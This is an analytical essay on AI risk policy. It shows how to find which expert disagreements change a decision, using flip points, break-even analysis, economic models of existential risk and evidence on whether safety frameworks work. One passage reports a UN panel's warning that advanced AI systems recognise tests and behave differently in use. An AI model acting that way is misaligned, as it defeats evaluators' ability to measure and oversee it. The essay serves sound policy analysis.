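# Which expert disagreements about AI risk would change a policy decision

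## What makes a disagreement matter to a decision

Experts on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, what would cause one, and whether governments could prevent it. Settling only some of these disputes could change what a government should do next. Identifying them requires examining the decision the government faces as well as the experts' views.

The size of a disagreement is a poor guide to whether it matters to a decision. Suppose a government is considering a rule that would make developers test advanced AI systems before release. The rule costs 10 units and halves the chance of an accident that would cost 1,000 units. If one adviser puts the chance of the accident without the rule at 5% and another puts it at 50%, both should support the rule, because it saves 25 units on average by the lower estimate and 250 by the higher one. If they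 instead put the chance at 1% and 3%, they should disagree about the rule, because it saves an average of only 5 units by the lower estimate, which is less than it costs, and 15 by the higher one.

| Chance of the accident without the rule | Average loss without the rule | Average loss with the rule, plus its cost | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 5 + 10 = 15 | No rule |
| 3% | 30 | 15 + 10 = 25 | Rule |
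| 5% | 50 | 25 + 10 = 35 | Rule |
| 50% | 500 | 250 + 10 = 260 | Rule |

The better option changes at 2%, where the average saving equals the cost. Estimates of 1% and 3% fall on either side of that figure, while 5% and 50% are both above it.

### The parts of a decision

A policy decision consists of options, states of the world, probabilities for those states, and the decision-maker's values for the outcomes. In the invented example, the options are to adopt the rule or not, and the states are an accident or no accident. The probabilities depend on the option (the rule reduces a 3% chance of an accident to 1.5%), and the values are the 10 and the 1,000 units.

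In a 1968 paper reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, pictured a decision problem as a machine with two sets of knobs and a meter. The decision-maker controls only one set, and the meter shows how valuable the result is. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), working at RAND, a US research institute, divided long-term policy problems in much the same way in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They listed near-term actions, uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, and measures for ranking the results, and they gave a separate heading to the relationships between actions and their consequences. The separate heading is useful for AI because an adviser can accept every figure about the danger and still doubt that testing would catch it.

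Identifying the options needs as much care as estimating the probabilities. An *option menu* is the set of policies a decision-maker is choosing among. If an agency can require tests but cannot ban a model, bans are not on its menu, so a dispute that bears only on bans cannot change its decision.

A *decision crux* is a disputed question whose answer would change which of the available policies the decision-maker should prefer. To test whether a question is a crux, an analyst evaluates the same decision under each of two experts' answers, holding everything else fixed, and checks whether the preferred policy changes.

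When two experts recommend different policies, their recommendations do not reveal which disagreement is responsible. They may disagree at once about the danger, the costs, what testing can find and how much weight a small chance of disaster deserves. An analyst can identify the disagreement responsible by varying one of these and holding the others fixed. Checking strictly one question at a time, however, misses pairs of disputes that reverse the choice only in combination. For instance, a government might keep a rule if the danger were somewhat smaller than it had assumed, or if the rule were somewhat less effective, but drop it if both were true.

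### Distance, belief and choice

A *belief crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk, whether or not it changes any policy. Suppose the adviser at 5% would move to 50% on learning that advanced systems resist attempts to switch them off. Resistance to shutdown is then a powerful belief crux for that adviser, but not a decision crux, because the testing rule is worth having at either estimate. A question can also be a decision crux without being a belief crux. Nobody's estimate of the risk depends on the cost of the rule, but an adviser at 3% who came to think it would cost more than 15 units should stop supporting it.

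People usually use "crux" in the belief sense. Field (2025) used it that way in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned is not the same as supporting a particular policy, and only about one in ten of the people Field invited replied. Still, the overlap suggests that people who think the danger is exaggerated can share a priority with people who don't.

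The width of an uncertain range can be a poor guide to how much learning the true value would improve a decision. In a 1966 paper, also in Howard and Matheson's collection, Howard analysed a company that is bidding for a contract and knows neither its own costs nor the lowest rival bid. Its costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The company does best to bid 1.25, for an expected profit of about 0.28. Learning its own costs before bidding would add about 0.01 to that profit. Learning the rival bid would add about 0.28, which is 27 times as much, although its range is only twice as wide.

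Learning the rival bid helps the company more than learning its own costs. If it knows the rival bid, it can win by bidding just below it, or stay out when the price is too low to be worth winning. If it knows only its costs, it can adjust its bid but still has to guess whether the bid will win. Wide uncertainty about AI can be like the company's uncertainty about its costs, in that resolving it has some value but little effect on the result.

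### Facts, definitions and values

All the disputes so far concerned facts. Disputes about words can also be decision cruxes, though many are not. The advisers at 1% and 3% might agree on every forecast and differ only over what counts as an accident, because one of them includes failures that a company contains in time. That dispute ends once the government specifies which loss the 1,000 units stand for. Similarly, Field notes that experts' answers to forecasting questions about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) vary with the definition a survey uses.

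A definition has more lasting consequences when it sets the scope of a rule. If a law applies to "advanced" systems, the meaning of "advanced" determines which developers must test their systems. Each reading is in effect a separate policy with its own cost and effect on risk, so a government may reasonably accept one and reject another.

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about a decision because their values differ. At a 1% chance of an accident, the invented rule costs 10 units and saves 5 on average, so a government that cares only about averages will reject it. A government that considers very large losses disproportionately bad might adopt it anyway, just as householders pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. Howard treated this attitude to risk as a separate component of the decision. He observed that most people are averse to risk and that few would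 bet next year's salary on double or nothing, even at fair odds. Lempert and colleagues count disagreement over how to value outcomes as one form of what they call deep uncertainty, alongside disagreement over probabilities and over how the world works. More research on AI will not settle a dispute over values, so a government whose choice depends on one has to settle it some other way.

### The spread of risk estimates, and what one number leaves out

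Published estimates of the danger from AI range from almost zero to almost 100%. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final) at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who thinks it is effectively zero. Both views are extremes. Field reports that in an older and much larger survey of machine-learning authors by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%, so most put it at 10% or lower.

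*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. It also cites superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.38%.

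If these were estimates of the invented accident, the sceptics' and superforecasters' figures would both count against the testing rule, and the concerned group's would count for it. The nearly fourfold gap between sceptics and superforecasters would not affect the decision. The real estimates are harder to use in a decision, partly because people tend to ask for a single probability of catastrophe, often called "p(doom)".

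Lohn objects that a single number mixes randomness with ignorance. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star while the other two are blank. Going by the visible sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But the evidence directly supports a star on only one of the six sides, and any of the three hidden sides might have one too, so the true probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the higher one Plausibility, terms from a branch of mathematics that deals with incomplete evidence. (Belief here is unrelated to belief cruxes.) There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to work out frequencies, so Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about them is more like the hidden sides of the die than the roll.

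Lohn divides an expert's position into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*), which together add up to 1. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and the ordinary probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). Because the ordinary probability leaves out ignorance, an expert who says 25% could hold 0.25 for catastrophe, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. A minister who heard only "25%" could not tell whether the expert was making a confident forecast or admitting to almost complete ignorance.

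The same formula can produce the 250-fold gap even if both groups find the case for catastrophe equally strong. If both have a *C* of 0.0005, but the sceptics hold 0.4995 against catastrophe and the concerned group only 0.0015, their probabilities are 0.1% and 25%. They would then disagree about the case against catastrophe and about how much remains unknown. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility and doubts that it describes the real groups. The concerned participants pointed to more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, and the sceptics pointed to the slowness of sweeping change, which suggests that the groups also differ on *C*.

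Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. This seems worth doing, since it takes little effort and can show whether research could narrow a dispute. But experts would still be putting numbers on things that nobody can measure, as Lohn concedes, and the methods for combining their answers can give very different results. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule yields a combined Plausibility of about 4% and another yields 32%.

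A more basic problem is that even a perfect estimate of the danger leaves out the options. Howard made the general point in 1966 about communications engineers' measure of information, which depends only on probabilities. If losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either event carries the same information by that measure. A government that learned the true probability of an AI catastrophe would still need to know how much each policy it was considering would lower it, and with what drawbacks. A single figure also doesn't show which policies the expert assumed. An expert who says 25% may already be assuming that governments will act, or that they won't, but the decision requires a separate estimate for each option.

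### Where the tools come from

The methods for handling such choices come from two traditions. In 1961 Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, which set out how to calculate the best choice using expert judgements expressed as probabilities. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalled that his former colleagues in statistics had violently opposed judgemental probabilities. He, Schlaifer and their students collected them anyway, many from design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts were willing but overconfident, and ranges that should have contained the truth half the time contained it about a third of the time. Ronald Howard independently adopted the name "decision analysis" at Stanford, and Raiffa's references list Howard's 1966 paper as the first in print to use it. At RAND, Lempert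 and colleagues later took up problems in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities. They proposed using computers to generate hundreds to millions of possible futures, then searching for policies that do reasonably well across a wide range of them. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says the method draws on decision analysis and aims for better decisions rather than better predictions.

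## Finding the point at which the preferred policy changes

A government can often tell whether a dispute over a number matters to its choice without deciding which expert is right. It works out the *flip point*, the value at which two policies would do equally well and the preferred policy changes, and checks whether the experts' estimates fall on both sides of it.

### Working out the flip point

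The choice between adopting the invented testing rule and doing without it shows the steps. Let *p* be the chance of the accident without the rule, *L* the loss if it happens (1,000 units), *C* the cost of the rule (10 units) and *e* the rule's *effectiveness*, the fraction by which it reduces the risk (50%). The net benefit of the rule is its average saving minus its cost:

net benefit = *p* × *e* × *L* − *C*

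The two options tie when the net benefit is zero, which gives the familiar 2%:

*p* = *C* / (*e* × *L*) = 10 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 2%

Experts who estimate the risk at 10% and 30% should both support the rule, because both estimates are above the flip point. Experts who estimate it at 0.5% and 10% should disagree about the rule, even though their estimates are closer together in percentage points. Ratios are no better a guide, since estimates of 1% and 3% differ by the same factor as 10% and 30%, but only the 1% and 3% estimates are on opposite sides of the flip point.

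An analyst can solve the same equation for any other quantity in it, such as the size of the loss, the cost of the policy or its effectiveness. If experts agree that the chance of an accident is 1% but disagree about how bad it would be, the flip point is a loss of 2,000 units. Each flip point holds only while the other quantities stay fixed. When there are more than two options, each pair has its own flip point.

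### Break-even analysis in regulation

Regulators have used this test, called break-even analysis, for decades. A US executive order allows agencies to adopt a regulation only if they can reasonably conclude that its benefits justify its costs, though it acknowledges that some benefits and costs are hard to quantify. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees regulation, repeats the requirement in *Circular A-4* (2023), its guidance on regulatory analysis. In the 2003 version, which the government restored in 2025, OMB told agencies that could not price important benefits to work out how small those benefits could be before the rule's net benefit fell to zero.

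Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, defended break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). One of his examples is a rule requiring rear-view cameras in all new vehicles. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million, but could put a price on only $265 million to $396 million of benefits. On most reasonable assumptions, Sunstein writes, the shortfall was at least $200 million. The department adopted the rule anyway, citing unpriced benefits such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own child. It did not do a formal break-even analysis. If it had, supporters and opponents could have argued about whether the unpriced benefits were worth roughly $200 million, which is easier than deciding their exact value.

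Sometimes a rough limit is enough to settle that question. Sunstein imagines a property company that needs to charge $800 a month for some new apartments for the project to be worthwhile. It does not know what they will rent for, but worse apartments nearby rent for $900, so it can go ahead. In the same way, an expert who will say only that the chance of the invented accident is "at least 5%" has told the government enough to choose the rule. Where an agency has no such limit, Sunstein suggests looking for a comparable benefit that already has a price, such as the roughly $9 million that US agencies then used as the value of a statistical life (based on what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death). If there is no comparable benefit either, the agency should state what information is missing and under what conditions the rule would be worth its cost.

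In *Breaking Bad?* (2014), a critical reply to Sunstein, the legal scholar Daniel Farber pointed out that agencies turn to break-even analysis when they know too little to make a single estimate. He doubted that they could then set reliable upper and lower limits. Officials may play down disasters that have not happened yet, or stop listening to colleagues who warn about them. Farber's examples include the failures to foresee that terrorists might fly passenger jets into buildings and that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown.

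Farber also warned against asking only whether the harm will probably exceed the break-even point. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the true probability of the invented accident is 0.5%, and a 10% chance that it is 30%. The expert's best guess is 0.5%, which is below the flip point of 2%, but the average is 3.45%, so the rule is worth having. Since the government in the example cares about average losses, it should compare the flip point with each expert's average rather than the expert's best guess.

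Comparisons with known prices can mislead too. Sunstein thought it would be hard to defend valuing a modest improvement in water quality as highly as a human life. Farber replied that the $9 million value placed on a life comes from the extra pay workers demand for risky jobs, and that a small improvement in a large body of water might easily be worth more than that to a commercial fishery. He added that break-even analysis encourages agencies to treat a decision as a choice between the proposal and nothing. The Department of Justice's proposed standards to prevent rape in prisons passed the break-even test so easily that several commentators asked for stricter ones. The department refused, on grounds that Farber considered dubious. Experts who agree that a proposal is better than nothing may still disagree about whether a stricter version would be better, and a single flip point will not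 reveal that disagreement.

Farber concluded that the case for break-even analysis was unproven, and noted that OMB treats the test as an aid while Sunstein comes close to letting it determine the decision. Sorting disputes is a less demanding use of the test than making the decision, but poorly chosen limits on the range of estimates still cause errors. An analyst who consults only experts who put the risk above 10%, when other informed people put it at 1%, will wrongly conclude that the dispute over the size of the risk doesn't matter.

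### Disputes over how much risk to accept

The quantity in dispute can also be a value. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford University, asked when a society should accept some risk of extinction in return for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A year of AI is therefore worth the risk at first if the 10% gain is more than six times the annual chance of extinction, so the preferred policy changes when that chance reaches about 1.7%.

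Jones tries annual risks of 1% and 2%, which he says are made up. At 2%, the society should not use the AI at all, whatever its risk aversion. At 1%, it should use the AI for a period that depends on its risk aversion. Jones measures risk aversion with a number that reflects how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a value of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much consumption grows. With a value of 1, the society should use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold at a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a value of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% at a 4% risk. Disagreement about risk aversion therefore changes the policy if the annual risk is 1%, but not if it is 2%.

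In a second model, the society decides once whether to use AI, and if it does, it faces the whole risk of extinction at that moment. Jones calculates the flip point, the highest risk worth taking, under several assumptions about what the AI would bring. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
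|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Suppose that two ministers both put the risk at 10% and expect growth of 10% a year, but one has a risk aversion of 1.01 and the other has a risk aversion of 2. The first should go ahead and the second should refuse, even though they agree on every fact. If they both became convinced that AI would also halve the death rate, both should go ahead despite their different risk aversion. The effect is so large because longer lives and extinction both affect survival, whereas extra consumption brings less and less benefit as people get richer. Whether AI would make people live much longer gets little attention in arguments about catastrophe, but in this model it is a decision crux for the more cautious minister.

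The exact cut-offs deserve little confidence. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a later paper, tries values of risk aversion from 0.7 to 2. It warns that such models take a measure of how individuals trade consumption now against consumption later and assume it also determines how much existential risk humanity should accept. Jones notes that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would dispute. His models also leave out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk.

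### Disputes over future generations

Another disagreement about values is whether it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Some longtermists (people especially concerned with humanity's distant future) believe it would be, and many people reject this. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government does not need to settle this question before spending much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

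Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade, which they expect to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, or about five in every nine. A cut of 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves an average of 181,500 lives across 330 million Americans. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range used by the Department of Transportation, that is worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade and reduce it by 7% for each year of delay, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. Both the total benefit and the share going to Americans already alive exceed the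 cost of the package.

A flip point shows how far an estimate can move before the preferred policy changes. On these figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or by about 0.08 points if only living Americans count. Above 0.08 points, someone who cares only about people alive today and someone who cares mostly about the distant future should both support it, but far below that they should disagree.

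The 0.1-point estimate is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to picture a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but concede that a full defence would take more space than they have. Most of the money would go on pandemics, with up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion total for AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

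That is a low bar for funding research, but a government can learn little from it about policies that cost much more. Shulman and Thornley say that a government which gave overwhelming weight to future generations might pay researchers to leave any field that posed even a very small risk, at great expense to people alive today. For a policy like that, the dispute about future generations may well be a decision crux.

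### When experts accept a number they would not have chosen

Shulman and Thornley's 7% is a discount rate, the annual rate at which an analyst marks down future benefits. Economists have long disagreed about what rate to use. At 1.4% a year, the rate used in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate policy, $1 million of benefits a century from now is worth about $250,000 today. At 4.5%, the long-term rate favoured by his critic William Nordhaus, it is worth about $12,000. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues note in *Discounting Disentangled* (2018) that the two men reached radically different conclusions about how much to do about climate change.

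Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on discounting. The academics recommended discount rates from 0% to 10% for long-term public projects, with a median of 2%. They also disagreed about the reasoning behind the rate, such as how far to discount well-being simply because it comes later. But they agreed much more about which rates were acceptable. More than three-quarters could accept 2%, and 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

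Most members of the profession would accept the same rate, but an official who saw only the recommended rates would think the profession had no usable advice. Surveys of AI experts could likewise ask which policies, or which estimates for use in policy, respondents would accept as well as which they prefer.

People who agree on a range of discount rates can still disagree about a particular project. For example, a sea wall that costs $100,000 and would prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years has a flip point of about 2.3%, so it is worth building at a discount rate of 1% or 2% but not at 3%. Anyone using the survey would still have to find the flip point of the project they are considering.

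### Where the test breaks down

The formula works only if the cost of a policy and the loss it prevents are on the same scale. An adviser who thinks the invented accident would be as bad as losing 5,000 units has a flip point of 0.4%, while one who accepts 1,000 units still has a flip point of 2%. They will disagree about the rule at any probability in between. The analyst can handle this by treating the size of the loss as the disputed quantity and solving for it. The problem is harder when someone denies that the cost and the loss can be compared at all, for example because one is money and the other is human dignity. Sunstein accepts that such goods differ in kind, but replies that a government always ends up spending some particular amount to protect them, whether or not it admits to making a trade-off. That seems right, and it gives the analyst a reason to ask for a figure, but it doesn't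 provide a way to make people agree on one.

The loss also has to be finite. As *L* grows, the flip point *C* / (*e* × *L*) shrinks towards zero. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, anyone who gives it any chance at all should support the testing rule just as firmly whether it costs 10 units or 10 million. Every policy that lowers the risk then passes the test, and the test cannot rank them by cost. Shulman and Thornley similarly object that the longtermist argument "overshoots" by justifying extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk.

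Infinities can also favor the opposite policy. In Jones's second model, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking if risk aversion is 1 or less and AI would bring infinite consumption. Almost no risk is worth taking if risk aversion is above 1, AI does not lengthen lives, and society values the distant future almost as much as the present. The results become erratic even before the totals reach infinity. With risk aversion of 3, infinite consumption and very little discounting, the highest acceptable risk is 0.9% if AI does not change the death rate and 91% if AI halves it.

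An analyst can get round this problem by starting with a limited part of the loss that everyone accepts, as Shulman and Thornley do when they count only the deaths of living Americans. If that part is enough to justify a policy, the policy is also justified for people who think extinction would be far worse than those deaths alone. If it isn't, the analyst has to ask how much the rest of the loss would have to be worth to justify the policy, and whether the people who disagree have estimates on both sides of that figure.

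## Disputes over the size of the risk and over whether policies reduce it

The formula for the net benefit of the testing rule multiplies the chance of the accident by the rule's effectiveness, so halving either one has the same effect. Disputes over the two still differ, because only effectiveness can be negative, which happens when a policy makes the danger worse. Effectiveness also varies from policy to policy, while the danger is the same whichever policy the government is considering.

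An adviser who puts the chance of the invented accident at 10% should support the rule if it is more than 10% effective. At exactly 10% effectiveness, the rule saves 10 units on average, which is what it costs. An adviser who puts the chance below 1% should reject the rule however effective it is. At 0.5%, for example, the accident costs only 5 units on average, so even a rule that always prevented it would save less than it costs. If the rule does nothing or backfires, no estimate of the danger, even 50%, would justify adopting it.

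Effectiveness matters more than the size of the risk when a government is choosing between policies. If two rules cost the same and address the same accident, the government should prefer the more effective one whether the chance of the accident is 1% or 50%. It needs an estimate of the risk only to decide whether to adopt either rule at all.

### Two objections that matter only together

Suppose the government believes that the chance of the accident is 10% and that the rule halves it. One adviser thinks the chance is only 3%, and another thinks the rule would reduce the chance by only 15%. The table shows the average saving minus the cost, in units.

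| Chance of the accident | Effectiveness 50% | Effectiveness 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 − 10 = 40 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| 3% | 15 − 10 = 5 | 4.5 − 10 = −5.5 |

If the government accepts either objection alone, the rule still has a net benefit of 5 units. If it accepts both, it should drop the rule, because the rule would cost 10 units and avert a loss of only 4.5. Testing the objections one at a time would not show that together they change the decision.

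Ten disputes with two possible answers each have 1,024 combinations, so checking them all is laborious. It is quicker to start by assuming the answer least favourable to the rule in each dispute. If the rule still comes out ahead, no other combination can reverse the choice. If it doesn't, the analyst has to ask whether anyone could reasonably hold all those views at once.

A single belief can often affect both how large an adviser thinks the risk is and whether they think a policy would reduce it. An adviser who thinks developers already test their systems thoroughly has reason to expect few accidents, and little benefit from a rule requiring tests. One who thinks advanced systems are good at hiding their faults has reason to expect more accidents, but also to doubt that testing would prevent them.

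### How much to spend when effectiveness is a guess

The economic model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of a year's output) to limit a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. US agencies now value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than US GDP per person.

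How much a society should actually spend depends on how much risk the money removes. In the model, the society faces a single risk of extinction ten years from now, which is 1% if it spends nothing. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this calculation. He then changes one assumption at a time:

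| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Spending can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |

The last figure is lower than the 15.8% in the first row because very effective spending produces most of its benefit early, so the society needs to spend less.

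None of these changes brings the best spending below 5% of GDP, but two of them together bring it to zero. Jones shows that the society should spend nothing if, approximately,

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1

where *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years of spending, and *W* is the expected value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. On the original assumptions, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls to 1.5 if the risk is half as large, and to 1.2 if *ξ* is 20%. With both changes it is 0.6, so the society should spend nothing. Jones does not report that combination, but it follows from his formula.

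Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, in which the risk ranged from 0% to 2% and the share of that risk that spending could remove ranged from 0% to 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, that share fell to 12.8%. These figures depend on ranges that Jones chose rather than measured, and he told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

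The model's ranges also allow for wasted spending but not for spending that raises the risk. That may be a fair assumption about some safety research, but it is a poor one about rules that change how companies and governments behave.

### How policies can fail or backfire

A rule can push work towards less careful developers. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes regulators as trying to hold developers accountable without driving innovation offshore. Suppose a rule halves the risk of an accident at the developers it covers, but a fifth of the work moves to countries without the rule, where developers are three times as likely to cause an accident as the covered developers were before the rule. The work that stays then carries 40% of the original risk and the work that moves carries 60%, so the rule does not reduce the total. If any more of the work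 moved, the rule would increase the total risk.

Competition can weaken safeguards even if no company moves, because one company's carelessness could lower standards at another that had been following the rules. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards.

Companies can also evade a rule. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a scholarly review, describes it as the first regulated market for AI audits and the early evidence from it as cautionary. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement. It called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling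 of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city's agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer could therefore avoid scrutiny by disclosing nothing. Because the review dealt with enforcement, it could not have shown whether the audits reduced discrimination.

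Complying with a rule achieves little if the rule measures the wrong thing. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first from a panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025, warns that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. A system that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in use. The panel also says that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, rather than the model alone.

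Rules can also entrench large companies, since a small developer may have to pay about as much for testing as a large one. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the six highest-scoring companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Big companies may find safety obligations easier to meet, or they may publish more about what they do. It is unclear whether entrenchment makes AI more dangerous. A government can supervise a few developers more easily than many, but the UN panel warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability. An analyst can count entrenchment as a drawback of a rule or, if it makes accidents more likely, lower the estimate of the rule's effectiveness, but should not count the same harm twice.

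### What is known about effectiveness

The UN panel counts over 40 types of instrument for governing AI and finds that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Some have no way to measure it, and others measure only inputs. The panel says that evidence of their effectiveness "remains thin", partly because many are new, and it plans a separate brief on how to evaluate them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reviewed recent governance frameworks, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and noted that most dated from 2025. It was too early to tell whether they would make AI safer.

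A company's commitment lowers the risk only if it requires something specific, the company keeps it, keeping it changes what the company would otherwise have done, and that change makes an accident less likely. Recent evaluations mainly cover what companies promise and whether they keep their promises.

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%, for a version of Anthropic's framework that the company has since replaced. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they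 would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, so anyone estimating how effective such a framework is would first have to guess what the company would do.

The scores cover written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they promise. For example, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues say that raising the typical framework to the 54% level could make AI substantially safer. They assume, but did not test, that better frameworks go with lower risk.

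Wang and colleagues examined whether 16 companies had kept eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust that the White House secured from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI the highest at 83% and Apple the lowest at 13%. The average was only 17% for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Eleven companies scored zero on this, but some of them may protect their weights without saying so. Wang and colleagues relied on what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public.

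Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had any effect, because a company might have taken the same steps without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly to show whether they changed what they were doing. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which draws on a public database of AI failures between 2020 and 2026, says it is still unclear whether accountability mechanisms work when an AI system causes harm. A database of failures that became public cannot show how many accidents a rule prevented.

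Without records, researchers can ask experts to estimate how well a policy works. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also acted to stop users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

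These medians imply that the measures would cut the risk by 68%. That is much more useful to a government than an estimate of the danger alone, but it is still a forecast, and it assumes that companies and governments would act. The institute later asked forecasters about a randomised trial of how much AI helps people with laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most of them slightly lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results, and their estimates became noticeably closer once they had also seen each other's forecasts. The trial provided evidence about the size of the risk, but not about how well the safeguards work. Researchers would need to test the safeguards to narrow that dispute in the same way.

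### Whether the debate is about the wrong question

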